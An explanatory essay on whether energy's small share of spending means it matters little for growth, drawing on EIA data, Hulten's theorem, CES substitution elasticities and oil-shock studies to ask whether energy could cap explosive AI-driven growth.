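# Energy in models of growth after AGI: small cost share or essential input?

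## What is the disagreement about energy and growth?

Economists and physical scientists have argued for decades about how much energy matters to economic growth. Households and firms in the United States spend about 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year) on fuel and electricity. Many economists infer from this small share that energy can play only a small part in growth. Ecological and biophysical economists, who study the economy as a physical system that runs on flows of energy and materials, reply that all production uses energy, and that a factory without power makes nothing. They argue that an energy shortage can therefore stop growth altogether, and that the low price of energy is a poor guide to its importance.

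Published views on how much energy matters to economic growth differ widely. *Comparing World Economic and Net Energy Metrics, Part 2* (King and colleagues, 2015) cites some work that treats all natural resources as possibly unimportant and other work that ranks energy above both labor and capital. The dispute now also matters for forecasts of growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Some of these forecasts have the world economy doubling every two or three years, and it is unclear whether that would require more energy and, if so, where the energy would come from.

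Both claims can be true, because they concern different events. Suppose a country loses 1 percent of its energy for a year. People give up the uses they value least, such as a few car journeys or a degree on the thermostat. The market price of energy is roughly what those last uses were worth, so the country loses about 1 percent of the 5 percent of GDP it spends on energy, or 0.05 percent of GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) gives the general rule for a perfectly competitive economy, called Hulten's theorem. If an industry's efficiency falls by a small percentage, total output falls by that percentage times the ratio of the industry's sales to total output.

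If the country lost all its energy, water pumps and tractors would stop, food would spoil, and output would fall to nearly nothing, whether energy took 5 percent of spending the year before or 15. So although the cost share is a good guide to the effect of a 1 percent loss, it doesn't help predict the effect of a total loss. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the effects of losses between these two.

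### How large is the cost share?

The energy cost share is spending on energy divided by GDP or by total production cost. The standard American series comes from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. EIA multiplies the amount of each fuel that homes, businesses, factories and vehicles use by the average price they paid. *Alaska residents spent three times more on energy than Florida residents* (2025) explains that EIA then subtracts spending on the coal and gas that power stations burned, because customers have already paid for that fuel in their electricity bills. The total for 2023 was nearly $1.6 trillion, or 5.7 percent of GDP. *Total energy price and expenditure estimates, 2024* puts spending for 2024 at $1.51 trillion, about 5.2 percent of a GDP of roughly $29 trillion.

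That figure includes household energy, which isn't used to produce anything for sale. Households spent $333 billion on energy for their homes in 2024, 22 percent of the national bill. This is consumption, so a model of production ought to leave it out, which lowers the share to about 4 percent. Gasoline for private cars should also come out. EIA's transport total doesn't separate private driving from freight and aviation, but *The shrinking economic weight of energy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts all gasoline spending at about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2024. The energy that American firms buy as an input therefore costs between 2.5 and 4 percent of GDP, so a production model that uses 5 percent, if anything, overstates energy's share.

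EIA counts final energy, the energy that reaches its user. Primary energy is the crude oil, coal and gas that come out of the ground, together with electricity from sources such as hydropower and nuclear plants. King and colleagues measured spending on primary energy. To avoid double counting, they included the fuel used by power stations and left out the electricity made from it, while EIA does the opposite. A primary measure leaves out much of the cost of running refineries, power stations and grids, so it is usually lower.

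Energy's cost share also depends on whether energy spending is divided by GDP or by gross output. EIA's *Primary Energy Consumption and Energy Expenditures Indicators* (2025) defines gross output as GDP plus the value of the intermediate goods and services that firms use up in production. According to King and colleagues, those intermediate purchases are about as large as GDP in most countries, so dividing by gross output roughly halves the share.

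Some writers instead use the energy industry's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other industries. This measures the industry's income rather than what users pay for energy. A country that imports all its oil can spend heavily on fuel and have almost no energy industry. Spending is the right measure for the small-share argument, which rests on what users are willing to pay, though it can be unusually high or low relative to GDP in a single region. Louisiana's energy spending reached 26.5 percent of the state's GDP in 2008 (EIA, *In 2016, U.S. energy expenditures per unit GDP were the lowest*, 2018), partly because its petrochemical plants use so much fuel. In the District of Columbia, which is full of offices, the ratio was 1.4 percent in 2023 (EIA, *Total energy price and expenditure estimates*).

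All of these measures have changed over time. The oil shocks of the 1970s raised the American share from 8.0 percent in 1970 to 13.7 percent in 1981, according to the annual series in EIA's *Energy Consumption, Expenditures, and Emissions Indicators Estimates, Selected Years, 1949-2010*. By 1999 it had fallen to 5.9 percent, a decline that EIA's *Energy Price Impacts on the U.S. Economy* attributes partly to cheaper oil and partly to lower energy intensity (energy used per dollar of GDP). Expensive oil raised the share again, to 9.8 percent in 2008. It was 5.6 percent in 2016 and 4.8 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and EIA's *U.S. energy spending increased by more than 20% in 2022* (2024) reports 6.7 percent for 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. So "about 5 percent" is fair for recent years, but in 1981 the share was almost three times its 2020 level.

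The newest figures also predate the energy shock of 2026. EIA reported in *What's New* (2026) that tankers could barely pass the Strait of Hormuz that summer and that Middle Eastern producers had halted part of their crude output. If 2026 follows the pattern of 1981 and 2008, energy's share will be higher that year.

Estimates for the whole world are less certain and mostly larger. King and colleagues assembled prices and quantities for 44 countries that make up more than 90 percent of world GDP. In those countries, spending on primary energy peaked at 10.3 percent of GDP in 1979, fell to 3.0 percent in 1998 and rose to 8.1 percent in 2008. Consumers worldwide spent nearly $10 trillion on energy in 2022, according to the International Energy Agency's *Strategies for Affordable and Fair Clean Energy Transitions* (2024). That was about a tenth of world GDP, in a year when energy prices were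 very high.

Agnolucci, De Lipsis and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution and implications of national energy cost shares*, used retail prices including taxes and found an average national share of 10.3 percent in 2005 and 8.7 percent in 2015. Their average weights all countries equally, whatever their size, and poorer countries tend to have higher shares. They also found that the share follows the price closely over a few years but much more loosely over decades. Between 1998 and 2008, prices rose by about 60 percent and the average share by more than 50 percent, so users had cut back little. Users adapt over longer periods. By 2018 the share was back to about its 1986 level, near 9 percent, although energy was roughly 50 percent more expensive than in 1986.

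### How inputs combine

Economists describe production with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of capital, labor, energy and other inputs. A bakery's production function would give how many loaves it can bake with a given number of ovens and given amounts of bakers' time, flour and electricity.

The output elasticity of an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more bakers' hours, with the same ovens and flour, yields 0.6 percent more bread, the output elasticity of labor in the bakery is 0.6. In competitive equilibrium, an input's output elasticity equals its share of cost. This result is called the cost-share theorem, and economists rely on it when they use spending data to set elasticities in growth models. For instance, Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, sets energy's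 share in production at 0.05 because that is around the American value of past decades. In that model, 1 percent more energy raises output by 0.05 percent.

A separate question is how easily one input can replace another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. For example, a household may keep warm with gas and insulation. If gas becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to insulation and the household responds by cutting its ratio of gas to insulation by 0.5 percent, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one takes a growing share of cost. Oil looked like a complement in the 1970s. Baqaee notes that when supply contracted, world oil sales rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980.

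An input is essential if output is zero without it, however much there is of everything else. A bakery, for example, can make bread without a delivery van but not without flour.

Even if energy is essential, it may not limit growth very much. Two production functions illustrate this, where *E* is energy, *X* is a bundle of all other inputs, and *Y* is output. *E* and *X* both equal 1 today. With σ = 1, the function is *Y* = *X*^0.95 × *E*^0.05. With σ = 0.5, it is *Y* = 1 / (0.95/*X* + 0.05/*E*). In both, energy is essential and has a cost share of 5 percent today. The table shows how much output is lost when energy falls and the other inputs stay fixed.

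| Fall in energy supply | Fall in output, σ = 1 | Fall in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 11% | 31% |
| 99% | 21% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An economist who saw only small changes in energy supply could not tell these two economies apart. Even after losing half their energy, their outputs differ by little more than a percentage point. But after a 99 percent loss, one still produces four-fifths of its former output and the other about a sixth. The values of σ here are illustrative, and in real economies σ may change over time and with the size of the shortage.

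The last term, "accumulable input", means an input whose stock people can increase by reinvesting output. A bakery's ovens are accumulable because the bakery can use its profits to buy more of them, but the hours in the baker's day are not.

### Explosive growth

The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether AI could make it grow ten times as fast. Explosive growth here means that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, which doubles the economy in less than three years. The US economy typically grows by only 2 to 3 percent a year, and the OECD's *Global economic outlook weakens amid energy shock and rising inflationary pressures* (2026) projected world growth of 2.8 percent for 2026.

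Extra machines add less and less to output today because there are only so many people to use them. In Davidson's example, a world with ten billion laptops would gain little from another billion. If AI systems could do the people's work, an economy could reinvest its output in more labor as well as more machines, without running short of either.

If that argument is right, workers would no longer limit growth, but energy might. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year is ten times as large after about nine years and a thousand times as large after about 26. If the number of machines and AI workers grew tenfold while the energy supply stayed the same, there would be 90 percent less energy for each unit of other inputs, as in the 90 percent row of the table.

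In the two functions above, a tenfold increase in the other inputs would raise output 8.9-fold with σ = 1 and 6.9-fold with σ = 0.5. A thousandfold increase would raise output to 708 times today's level with σ = 1, but to less than 20 times with σ = 0.5, and adding still more of those inputs could not raise it past 20.

Energy supply would grow too. People build solar panels and power stations out of the same output they use to make ovens and laptops, so energy may also be partly accumulable. The disagreement is about whether, in an attempt to grow the economy tenfold or a thousandfold, energy would be too small a cost to matter much or would limit growth because nothing happens without it.

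## Why would a small cost share mean a small effect on growth?

The argument starts with a single firm deciding how much energy to buy. Suppose a bakery takes in $1 million a year, just covers its costs, and spends $50,000 on electricity. Another 1 percent of electricity would cost $500. The bakery would buy more if the extra bread sold for more than that, and cut back if it sold for less. It therefore settles where the last 1 percent of electricity adds about $500 of bread, or 0.05 percent of sales. Since 1 percent more electricity raises output by about 0.05 percent, the bakery's output elasticity of energy is about 0.05, which is also energy's share of its costs.

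The general derivation follows the same steps. Let output be *Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*, *E*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *E* is energy. Output sells at price *p* and energy costs *q* per unit. The firm buys energy until one more unit adds as much to revenue as it costs:

*p* × ∂*F*/∂*E* = *q*

Multiplying both sides by *E*/(*pY*) gives

(∂*F*/∂*E*) × (*E*/*Y*) = *qE*/(*pY*)

The left side is the output elasticity of energy, and the right side is energy spending as a share of revenue. The same equality holds for capital and labor. If doubling all inputs doubles output, the three elasticities add up to one, so payments for the inputs use up all the revenue and each input's revenue share equals its cost share. This result is called the cost-share theorem. *Economic Growth in the USA and Germany 1960–2013* (Lindenberger, Weiser and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost shares in highly industrialized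 countries at roughly 25 percent for capital, 70 percent for labor and 5 percent for energy. By the theorem, 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.7 percent, 14 times as much as 1 percent more energy.

### Growth accounting with energy

Economists apply the theorem to whole economies through growth accounting, a method that goes back to Robert Solow's work of 1957. Solow took the growth of output, subtracted the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share, and attributed the remainder to technical progress. Economists call the remainder the residual. With energy included, the equation is

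*y* = *αk* + *βl* + *γe* + *a*

where *y*, *k*, *l* and *e* are the yearly growth rates of output, capital, labor and energy, *α*, *β* and *γ* are the three cost shares, and *a* is the residual.

Energy entered these calculations in the 1970s. After the oil embargo of October 1973, *U.S. Energy Policy and Economic Growth, 1975-2000* (Hudson and Jorgenson, 1974) joined a growth model of the United States to a model of nine industries, five of which supplied energy. Earlier models of trade between industries assumed a fixed mix of inputs for each product. Hudson and Jorgenson let the mix change with prices, and concluded that the country could use much less energy without economic cost. Berndt and Wood studied how American manufacturers combined capital, labor, energy and materials between 1947 and 1971. They recalled in 1988 that when energy became 1 percent more expensive, manufacturers used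 about 0.5 percent less of it. Manufacturers replaced some of the energy with labor but also wanted less capital, which surprised engineers, who expected firms to save energy by buying better equipment.

If energy makes up 5 percent of costs, energy use that grows by 2 percent a year adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. An economy growing by 3 percent a year would still grow by 2.9 percent if its energy use stopped rising.

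If energy's cost share is 5 percent, a flat energy supply slows even explosive growth only slightly. Suppose capital and labor, including AI workers, grow by 30 percent a year while energy supply stays flat. Leaving out the residual, output grows by 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 percent a year. That is 1.5 percentage points lower than if energy grew by 30 percent too, and output doubles in about 2.8 years instead of 2.6. This holds only while energy's share stays at 5 percent, and it wouldn't stay there if σ were below 1.

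Ernst Berndt used the equation, with materials as a fourth input, to test whether energy explained the slowdown in American manufacturing after 1973. Energy was about 1.5 percent of manufacturers' costs before 1973 and averaged 2.1 percent from 1973 to 1977. Multiplying Berndt's average shares by the average growth rates gives each input's contribution, in percentage points a year. The rows don't add up exactly because they use averages for each period.

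| | 1965–73 | 1973–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Capital | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Labor | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Energy | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Residual | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Output growth | 3.83 | 1.03 |

Output growth fell by 2.8 percentage points, and slower growth in energy use accounts for about 0.02 points of that fall. In other data sets, which count the crude oil that goes into refineries, energy makes up 4 to 5 percent of manufacturing costs. Even with a 5 percent share, energy would account for only 0.1 points of the slowdown. Berndt concluded that energy had no significant direct role, but couldn't establish what had caused the slowdown.

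### Effects through investment

Growth accounting measures only direct effects. If cheap energy leads firms to install more machines, the method credits the extra output to capital. *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (Hulten 1978) estimates the size of a similar indirect effect for technical progress. Between 1948 and 1966 the residual, which is the usual measure of technical progress, made up 34 percent of American growth by the usual method, and nearly 64 percent once Hulten also counted the capital that people accumulated because of technical progress.

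In an ordinary economy, this feedback adds only modestly to the effect of an energy loss. With a capital share of 25 percent and a constant saving rate, a permanent 1 percent loss of energy lowers output by 0.05 percent at first. Lower output reduces investment, and once the capital stock has adjusted, the loss is 0.05/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.067 percent.

The feedback is much stronger if AI workers mean that labor can be accumulated like capital. In the example with flat energy supply, the other inputs can't keep growing by 30 percent a year if they are built from output that grows more slowly. If the economy reinvests a fixed fraction of output and nothing wears out, their growth slows to about 27 percent a year by the time they are ten times as large, and to 21 percent after a thousandfold increase. The loss is therefore 1.5 points only at the start, and it grows as the other inputs accumulate.

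Hudson and Jorgenson (1978), in *Energy Prices and the U.S. Economy, 1972-1976*, estimated that higher oil prices had large indirect effects on the economy of the 1970s. They compared a simulation using actual oil prices with one that held oil prices at their 1972 level. By 1976 the higher prices had reduced energy use by 8.8 percent and real gross national product by 3.2 percent. Energy spending was about 8 percent of GDP in 1970, so losing that much energy would directly reduce output by only about 0.7 percent. Hudson and Jorgenson attributed the fall in output to lower investment and to firms' replacing energy with inputs that could have produced something else. They expected growth to return to its old rate eventually, but output to remain on a lower path.

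Berndt found little sign of the investment effect in manufacturing, where capital per hour of work grew by 2.5 percent a year after 1973, compared with 2.9 percent before. But Hudson and Jorgenson's estimate depended heavily on shifts in spending between industries, which Berndt didn't examine.

### Hulten's theorem

The cost-share theorem is about the quantity of an input, whereas Hulten's theorem is about productivity and applies to an economy where industries buy from one another. Hulten's theorem weights each industry's productivity change by that industry's sales relative to GDP.

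The calculation uses an industry's sales, even though GDP is the sum of value added, because an industry that becomes more productive also saves on the supplies it buys. For example, an electricity industry might have sales of $400 billion in an economy with a GDP of $10 trillion. It spends $250 billion on fuel and other supplies, and the remaining $150 billion is its value added, which goes to its workers and owners. If the industry becomes 1 percent more productive, it can generate the same electricity with 1 percent less of everything. That frees $2.5 billion of supplies and $1.5 billion of its own labor and capital. The economy can use the whole $4 billion elsewhere, so GDP rises by 0.04 percent. A calculation based on value added would leave out the $2.5 billion of supplies.

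The weights add up to more than one because industries sell to one another as well as to final buyers, so total sales exceed GDP. Hulten explains that when one industry produces more, part of the increase becomes an input for other industries, which can then produce more too.

*Hulten's Theorem* (Mukoyama, 2021) gives a short proof. An efficient economy already uses its labor and materials as well as it can, so moving a little of them from one industry to another gains almost nothing. If the electricity industry becomes 1 percent more productive, the gain is therefore the value of 1 percent more electricity at its current price. People may then rearrange production to use the extra electricity, but for a small change the further benefit is negligible.

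The theorem also covers energy efficiency. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that using an input more efficiently is equivalent to raising productivity in an imaginary industry that supplies it. So if all users got 1 percent more out of their energy, output would rise as much as if they had 1 percent more energy.

Baqaee and Farhi also compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of about 4 percent of American GDP, so by Hulten's theorem a small loss of productivity in either would reduce GDP by the same amount. But Baqaee and Farhi show that a large loss would be much worse in electricity.

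Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, extended the theorem to effects over time. They split each industry's weight into its effect on consumption now and its effect on later consumption through investment. For construction, later consumption accounts for 93 percent of the weight. The recent rise in the price of imported crude oil falls on sectors whose effects are mostly immediate, and in their model the impact of the price rise fades within a year. Investment matters much less for this oil shock than it did in Hudson and Jorgenson's simulation of the 1970s.

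### What the argument assumes

Energy's cost share matches its output elasticity only if prices reflect what energy is worth to its users. If a government caps the price of electricity and rations the supply, a bakery that pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour might be willing to pay 30 for more. The output elasticity of electricity would then be about three times what the bakery's spending suggests. Market power among firms that use energy is less of a problem. A firm that charges 20 percent more than its costs still has reason to keep those costs down, so energy's share of cost remains a good measure even though its share of revenue is too low.

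Firms must also be able to adjust how much energy they use with their other inputs. A bakery whose oven runs on a fixed current can't do this until it replaces the oven. Berndt estimated that when energy prices rose by 1 percent, manufacturers cut their energy use by only 0.15 to 0.2 percent in the short run. Lindenberger and colleagues, including the physicist Reiner Kümmel, reject the cost-share theorem altogether because, they argue, limits on automation and machine capacity keep firms from choosing their inputs freely.

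The argument also assumes that energy has no unpriced effects on other people. If smoke from a power station makes workers elsewhere ill, the station's electricity adds less to national output than its price implies. Unpriced benefits would have the opposite effect. A chapter on electricity from the National Academies reports that productivity in many industries grew faster when electricity was cheaper. If cheap power encourages innovations that other firms can copy, buyers won't pay for that benefit, and energy's cost share will understate what it adds to output.

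Both theorems are also exact only for very small changes, because prices and cost shares can move as energy becomes scarcer.

### Water, diamonds and energy

Economists who make this argument accept that energy is indispensable. They usually point to water and diamonds: people need water to survive and don't need diamonds, yet a bucket of water costs almost nothing. Where water is plentiful, people have enough to drink and use the last bucket for something less important, such as washing the car. The price of water depends on the value of that last bucket, and the price of energy likewise depends on the value of the last unit used.

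Knowing that an input is essential doesn't show how much it contributes to growth. Output would be zero without energy, but also without water or without workers (at least until machines can replace them). Crediting each of these inputs with all the output that depends on it would count the same output several times. Cost shares avoid this because they add up to one.

The same reasoning implies a limit on how much abundant energy could raise output. Berndt quotes a 1950 estimate by Herbert Simon that cheap atomic power, available anywhere, would raise American incomes by no more than about 1 percent in the short run. Simon thought the gain could grow over the years if people invested some of the extra income. In a production function with σ = 0.5 and a 5 percent energy share, even unlimited energy would raise output by only 5.3 percent if the other inputs stayed the same.

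The economists' case is strongest when it includes people's responses to scarcity. If energy began to hold back growth, buyers would bid up its price, making it more profitable to build power stations and to invent machines that need less power. Casey (2017) modeled the second response in an economy where nobody can replace energy with other inputs in the short run. When energy becomes expensive, researchers work more on energy efficiency and less on other technologies, and firms later buy machines that need less energy. In the long run, energy's share of spending stays constant, as it would if σ were 1. So a small cost share could remain a good guide to energy's effect on growth even if existing machines can't run on less energy.

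That adjustment takes time. Explosive growth would speed up one part of it, the replacement of old machines. If the stock of machines grew tenfold in nine years, at least nine-tenths of the machines would be less than nine years old. It is less clear whether their designs could improve fast enough for the economy to produce ten times as much with the same energy supply.

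## When does the cost share stop being a good guide?

A large loss of energy can be treated as a series of small ones. Hulten's theorem is accurate for each small loss, as long as the calculation uses energy's cost share at that step. Suppose a country loses 10 percent of its energy. If energy's share stays at 5 percent throughout, output falls by about 0.5 percent. If the share climbs steadily from 5 to 15 percent as energy becomes scarcer, the average share is 10 percent, and output falls by about 1 percent.

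Baqaee and Farhi used this reasoning to extend Hulten's theorem to larger shocks. Let *A* be an industry's productivity and *λ* its sales relative to GDP. Hulten's theorem is

d log *Y* / d log *A* = *λ*

and differentiating once more gives

d² log *Y* / d(log *A*)² = d*λ* / d log *A*

The left side measures how the effect of a productivity change grows or shrinks as the change gets bigger. It equals the change in the industry's own sales share. If the share rises when the industry becomes less productive, losses are larger than Hulten's theorem implies and gains are smaller. If the share falls instead, losses are smaller and gains are larger. The theorem is exact for large shocks only if the share stays constant, as it does with a Cobb–Douglas production function, where σ = 1.

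The formula becomes more specific when the amounts of energy and other inputs are fixed and σ is the same everywhere. If *s* is energy's share, then

d*s* / d log *E* = −(1/σ − 1) × *s*(1 − *s*)

When energy becomes 1 percent scarcer relative to other inputs, its relative price rises by 1/σ percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and those inputs. With σ = 0.5, the price rises by 2 percent, so users spend about 1 percent more on energy while getting 1 percent less of it, and energy's cost share rises from 5 to about 5.05 percent. With σ = 0.1, the price rises by 10 percent and the share reaches about 5.4 percent.

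### Crude oil in the 1970s

Baqaee and Farhi applied their result to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Crude oil cost $3.50 a barrel in 1972 and $37 at its peak in 1980. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. They measured the shock by comparing world oil production with its usual growth, and found a cumulative shortfall of 13 percent between 1973 and 1980.

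With the 1972 share, Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 1.8 percent × 13 percent, or 0.23 percent of world output. With the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, the loss is 0.61 percent. The correction makes the estimated loss about 2.6 times as large, and the ratio would be the same for a shortfall of 5 or 20 percent.

The size of the loss is less certain than the ratio. Oil production also falls when a recession reduces demand, so the slump may have caused part of the 13 percent fall. In a 2017 draft, Baqaee and Farhi estimated the two losses at 0.6 and 2.3 percent, nearly three and four times the published figures. The published calculation also leaves out the fall in investment that Hudson and Jorgenson blamed for much of the damage in the United States.

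Even the corrected loss is only about a fifth of the world economy's growth in an ordinary year, but it is still hard to reconcile with a fixed cost share. As Baqaee notes, a given loss of oil would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Averaging the two shares is also possible only after the event. To forecast the loss from a future shortage, one has to predict how far the share will rise, which requires an estimate of σ.

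### Halving the energy supply

The two production functions in the first section, with σ = 1 and σ = 0.5, belong to one family, the CES functions (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With energy *E*, all other inputs *X*, and an energy share of 5 percent today, the general form is

*Y* = [0.95 × *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.05 × *E*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, *X*, *E* and *Y* all equal 1 today. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. As σ approaches 0, the economy needs energy and other inputs in fixed proportions, and output equals the smaller of *X* and *E*.

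The table shows what happens when energy supply halves or doubles and the other inputs stay the same.

| σ | Output if energy halves | Energy share after halving | Output if energy doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.4% | 5% | +3.5% |
| 0.5 | −4.8% | 9.5% | +2.6% |
| 0.25 | −9.5% | 30% | +1.5% |
| 0.1 | −30% | 96% | +0.6% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −50% | 100% | 0 |

A forecaster can still learn almost nothing about a large shortage from a small one. Baqaee and Farhi's correction doesn't fully solve this problem if the forecaster has only today's numbers. At σ = 0.1, it gives a loss of 13 percent when energy halves, less than half the true figure, because energy's cost share rises faster and faster as energy runs short.

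Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, described a more extreme loss in November 2013, in a speech at the *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer* (Summers 2013). He compared the financial crisis to a power failure. Summers joked that some economists would point out that electricity was only 4 percent of the economy and conclude that if 80 percent of it went off, "you couldn't possibly have lost more than 3% of the economy". He expected GDP to collapse, and he called the economists' argument stupid in the unedited wording that Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* printed.

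The imaginary economists in Summers's example of a months-long outage multiplied 4 percent by 80 percent. In a CES function with a 4 percent share for electricity, losing 80 percent of it lowers output by 6 percent at σ = 1, 14 percent at σ = 0.5, 45 percent at σ = 0.25 and 71 percent at σ = 0.1. A collapse therefore requires σ of about a quarter or less. A value that low is plausible for an outage of a few months, because hardly anyone could replace their equipment in that time. It is less plausible for a shortage that develops over twenty years.

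### Moving workers into energy production

In the calculations so far, energy becomes scarce and nobody can produce more of it. Baqaee and Farhi also studied economies that can move workers into energy production, and found much smaller losses.

Suppose 5 of every 100 workers produce energy, the other 95 produce everything else, and the economy needs energy in fixed proportion to output. If the energy workers become half as productive and nobody can change jobs, output halves. If workers can move freely, the old level of output would take 10 energy workers and 95 others, or 105 in all. The economy has only 100, so output falls to 100/105 of its old level, a loss of 4.8 percent. That is the same loss as with σ = 0.5 and a fixed energy supply, even though here no user can substitute anything for energy.

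In Baqaee and Farhi's formula, the factor (1/σ − 1) becomes (1 − σ) when workers can move freely. At σ = 0.1, it drops from 9 to 0.9. A low σ is therefore most dangerous when the energy supply can't expand, so it matters whether machines could increase it.

Oil production is hard to expand quickly. Baqaee and Farhi simulated the American economy with data on 88 industries, excluding government, and found that a large negative shock to oil and gas reduced output more than the same shock to any other industry. It reduced output much more than a shock to retail trade, which has similar sales. Almost every industry uses oil and gas, so consumers can't avoid the shortage by buying different products. Oil and gas producers also buy relatively little from other industries, so diverting supplies to them does little to ease the shortage.

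### Growing everything except energy

Under explosive growth, energy becomes scarce if machines and AI workers multiply faster than its supply, even if that supply never falls.

To see the effect, hold *E* at 1 in the CES function and let *X* grow. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term containing *X* shrinks towards zero. Only the energy term remains, and output approaches

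0.05^(σ/(σ−1)) = 20^(σ/(1−σ))

However many machines and AI workers the economy adds, it can't exceed this ceiling.

| σ | Output when *X* is up 10-fold | Energy share at that point | Output when *X* is up 1,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 5% | 708 | none |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 10% | 328 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 34% | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 98% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | almost 100% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

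At σ = 1, a thousandfold rise in *X* lowers output per unit of *X* by only 29 percent, and growth can continue without limit. At σ = 0.25, output less than triples. But a σ below 1 may have little practical effect for a long time. At σ = 0.75, the ceiling is 8,000 times today's output, and an economy growing by 30 percent a year would need 34 years to reach it.

At σ = 0.5, the slowdown would come within two decades. If other inputs grew by 30 percent a year and energy stayed flat, output would grow by about 28 percent in the first year and about 4 percent in the eighteenth. The reinvestment feedback from the previous section would bring the slowdown sooner. By the time *X* had grown tenfold, its growth would have fallen to about 21 percent a year, and output would be growing by about 14 percent.

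If energy supply grows too, the growth of output is approximately

*g*_Y = (1 − *s*) × *g*_X + *s* × *g*_E

where *g* is a yearly growth rate and *s* is energy's current share. This is the growth accounting equation without a residual, except that the share now changes from year to year. Suppose other inputs grow by 30 percent a year, energy by 10 percent, and σ is 0.5. Output grows by 29 percent at first, by about 23 percent after 14 years, and by about 13 percent after 28. Energy's share rises towards 100 percent, and the growth of output falls towards that of energy. At σ = 1 output would keep growing by 29 percent.

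### Living on a finite stock

Economists encountered the same limit in the 1970s, when they asked whether an economy could survive indefinitely on a finite stock of oil. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal studied this in 1974 using CES functions and found that the answer depends on σ.

If σ is below 1, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit. In the example with σ = 0.5, the limit is 20 times today's figure. A finite stock can then produce only a finite amount of output over all future years, so output must eventually decline towards zero, however much capital people accumulate.

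If σ is above 1, the resource isn't essential. Sinn (1981) reports Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz's finding that an economy can then maintain constant consumption forever while it uses up the resource. A σ above 1 is hard to believe for energy as a whole, because with σ = 2 and a 5 percent share, an economy that lost all its energy would still produce 90 percent of its former output.

At σ = 1 the resource is essential, but the economy may still be able to keep output constant forever. Solow showed that this depends on whether capital's output elasticity, *α*, is larger than the resource's, *γ*. Suppose that labor is constant, capital never wears out and technology doesn't improve. If people invest the same amount every year, capital grows in proportion to time *t*. To keep output constant, resource use must then fall in proportion to *t*^(−*α*/*γ*). The sum of that use over all future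 years is finite only if *α* exceeds *γ*.

With the cost shares that Lindenberger and colleagues report, *α* is 0.25 and *γ* is 0.05, so the condition holds easily, but it does so because the function with σ = 1 allows extreme substitution. An economy that doubled its capital could produce the same output with one thirty-second of the energy. Economists can't tell whether that is possible from the small price changes they usually observe.

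Dasgupta and Heal's result for σ below 1 is too pessimistic for an economy that runs on sunlight, because using sunlight now doesn't reduce how much arrives later. Such an economy could level off at the ceiling instead of declining, and it could raise the ceiling by capturing more of the light.

### Energy as a slow-growing sector

The rise of energy's share in these examples is a case of Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often end up with a smaller share of GDP because their products become so cheap. Spending moves to industries that improve slowly, which then have more influence on the growth of the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that this effect may also restrain growth from AI, because growth may depend less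 on what the economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

This effect was large in the last century. American productivity grew by 68 percent between 1948 and 2014. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that it would have grown by about 87 percent if each industry had kept its 1948 weight.

Computers show the same effect for an input that has grown quickly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its users aren't 100 million times as productive. According to Jones's slides on the subject, information technology made up roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of value added throughout the past four decades, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include this effect in a model of automation by setting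 the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. Total output then stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks, just as it does with infinite *X* in the CES example.

Energy could become one of the slow sectors. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) argues that AI can't create land or natural resources, so energy and physical goods would stay scarce even if digital entertainment became unlimited. The past half century gives only weak support for this. Energy's share of American GDP is lower than it was in 1970, though the economy is several times larger. If σ is below 1, a falling share means that energy supply, adjusted for efficiency, grew faster than the other inputs. But those inputs grew by a few percent a year, and the energy industry has never had to keep up with 30 percent growth.

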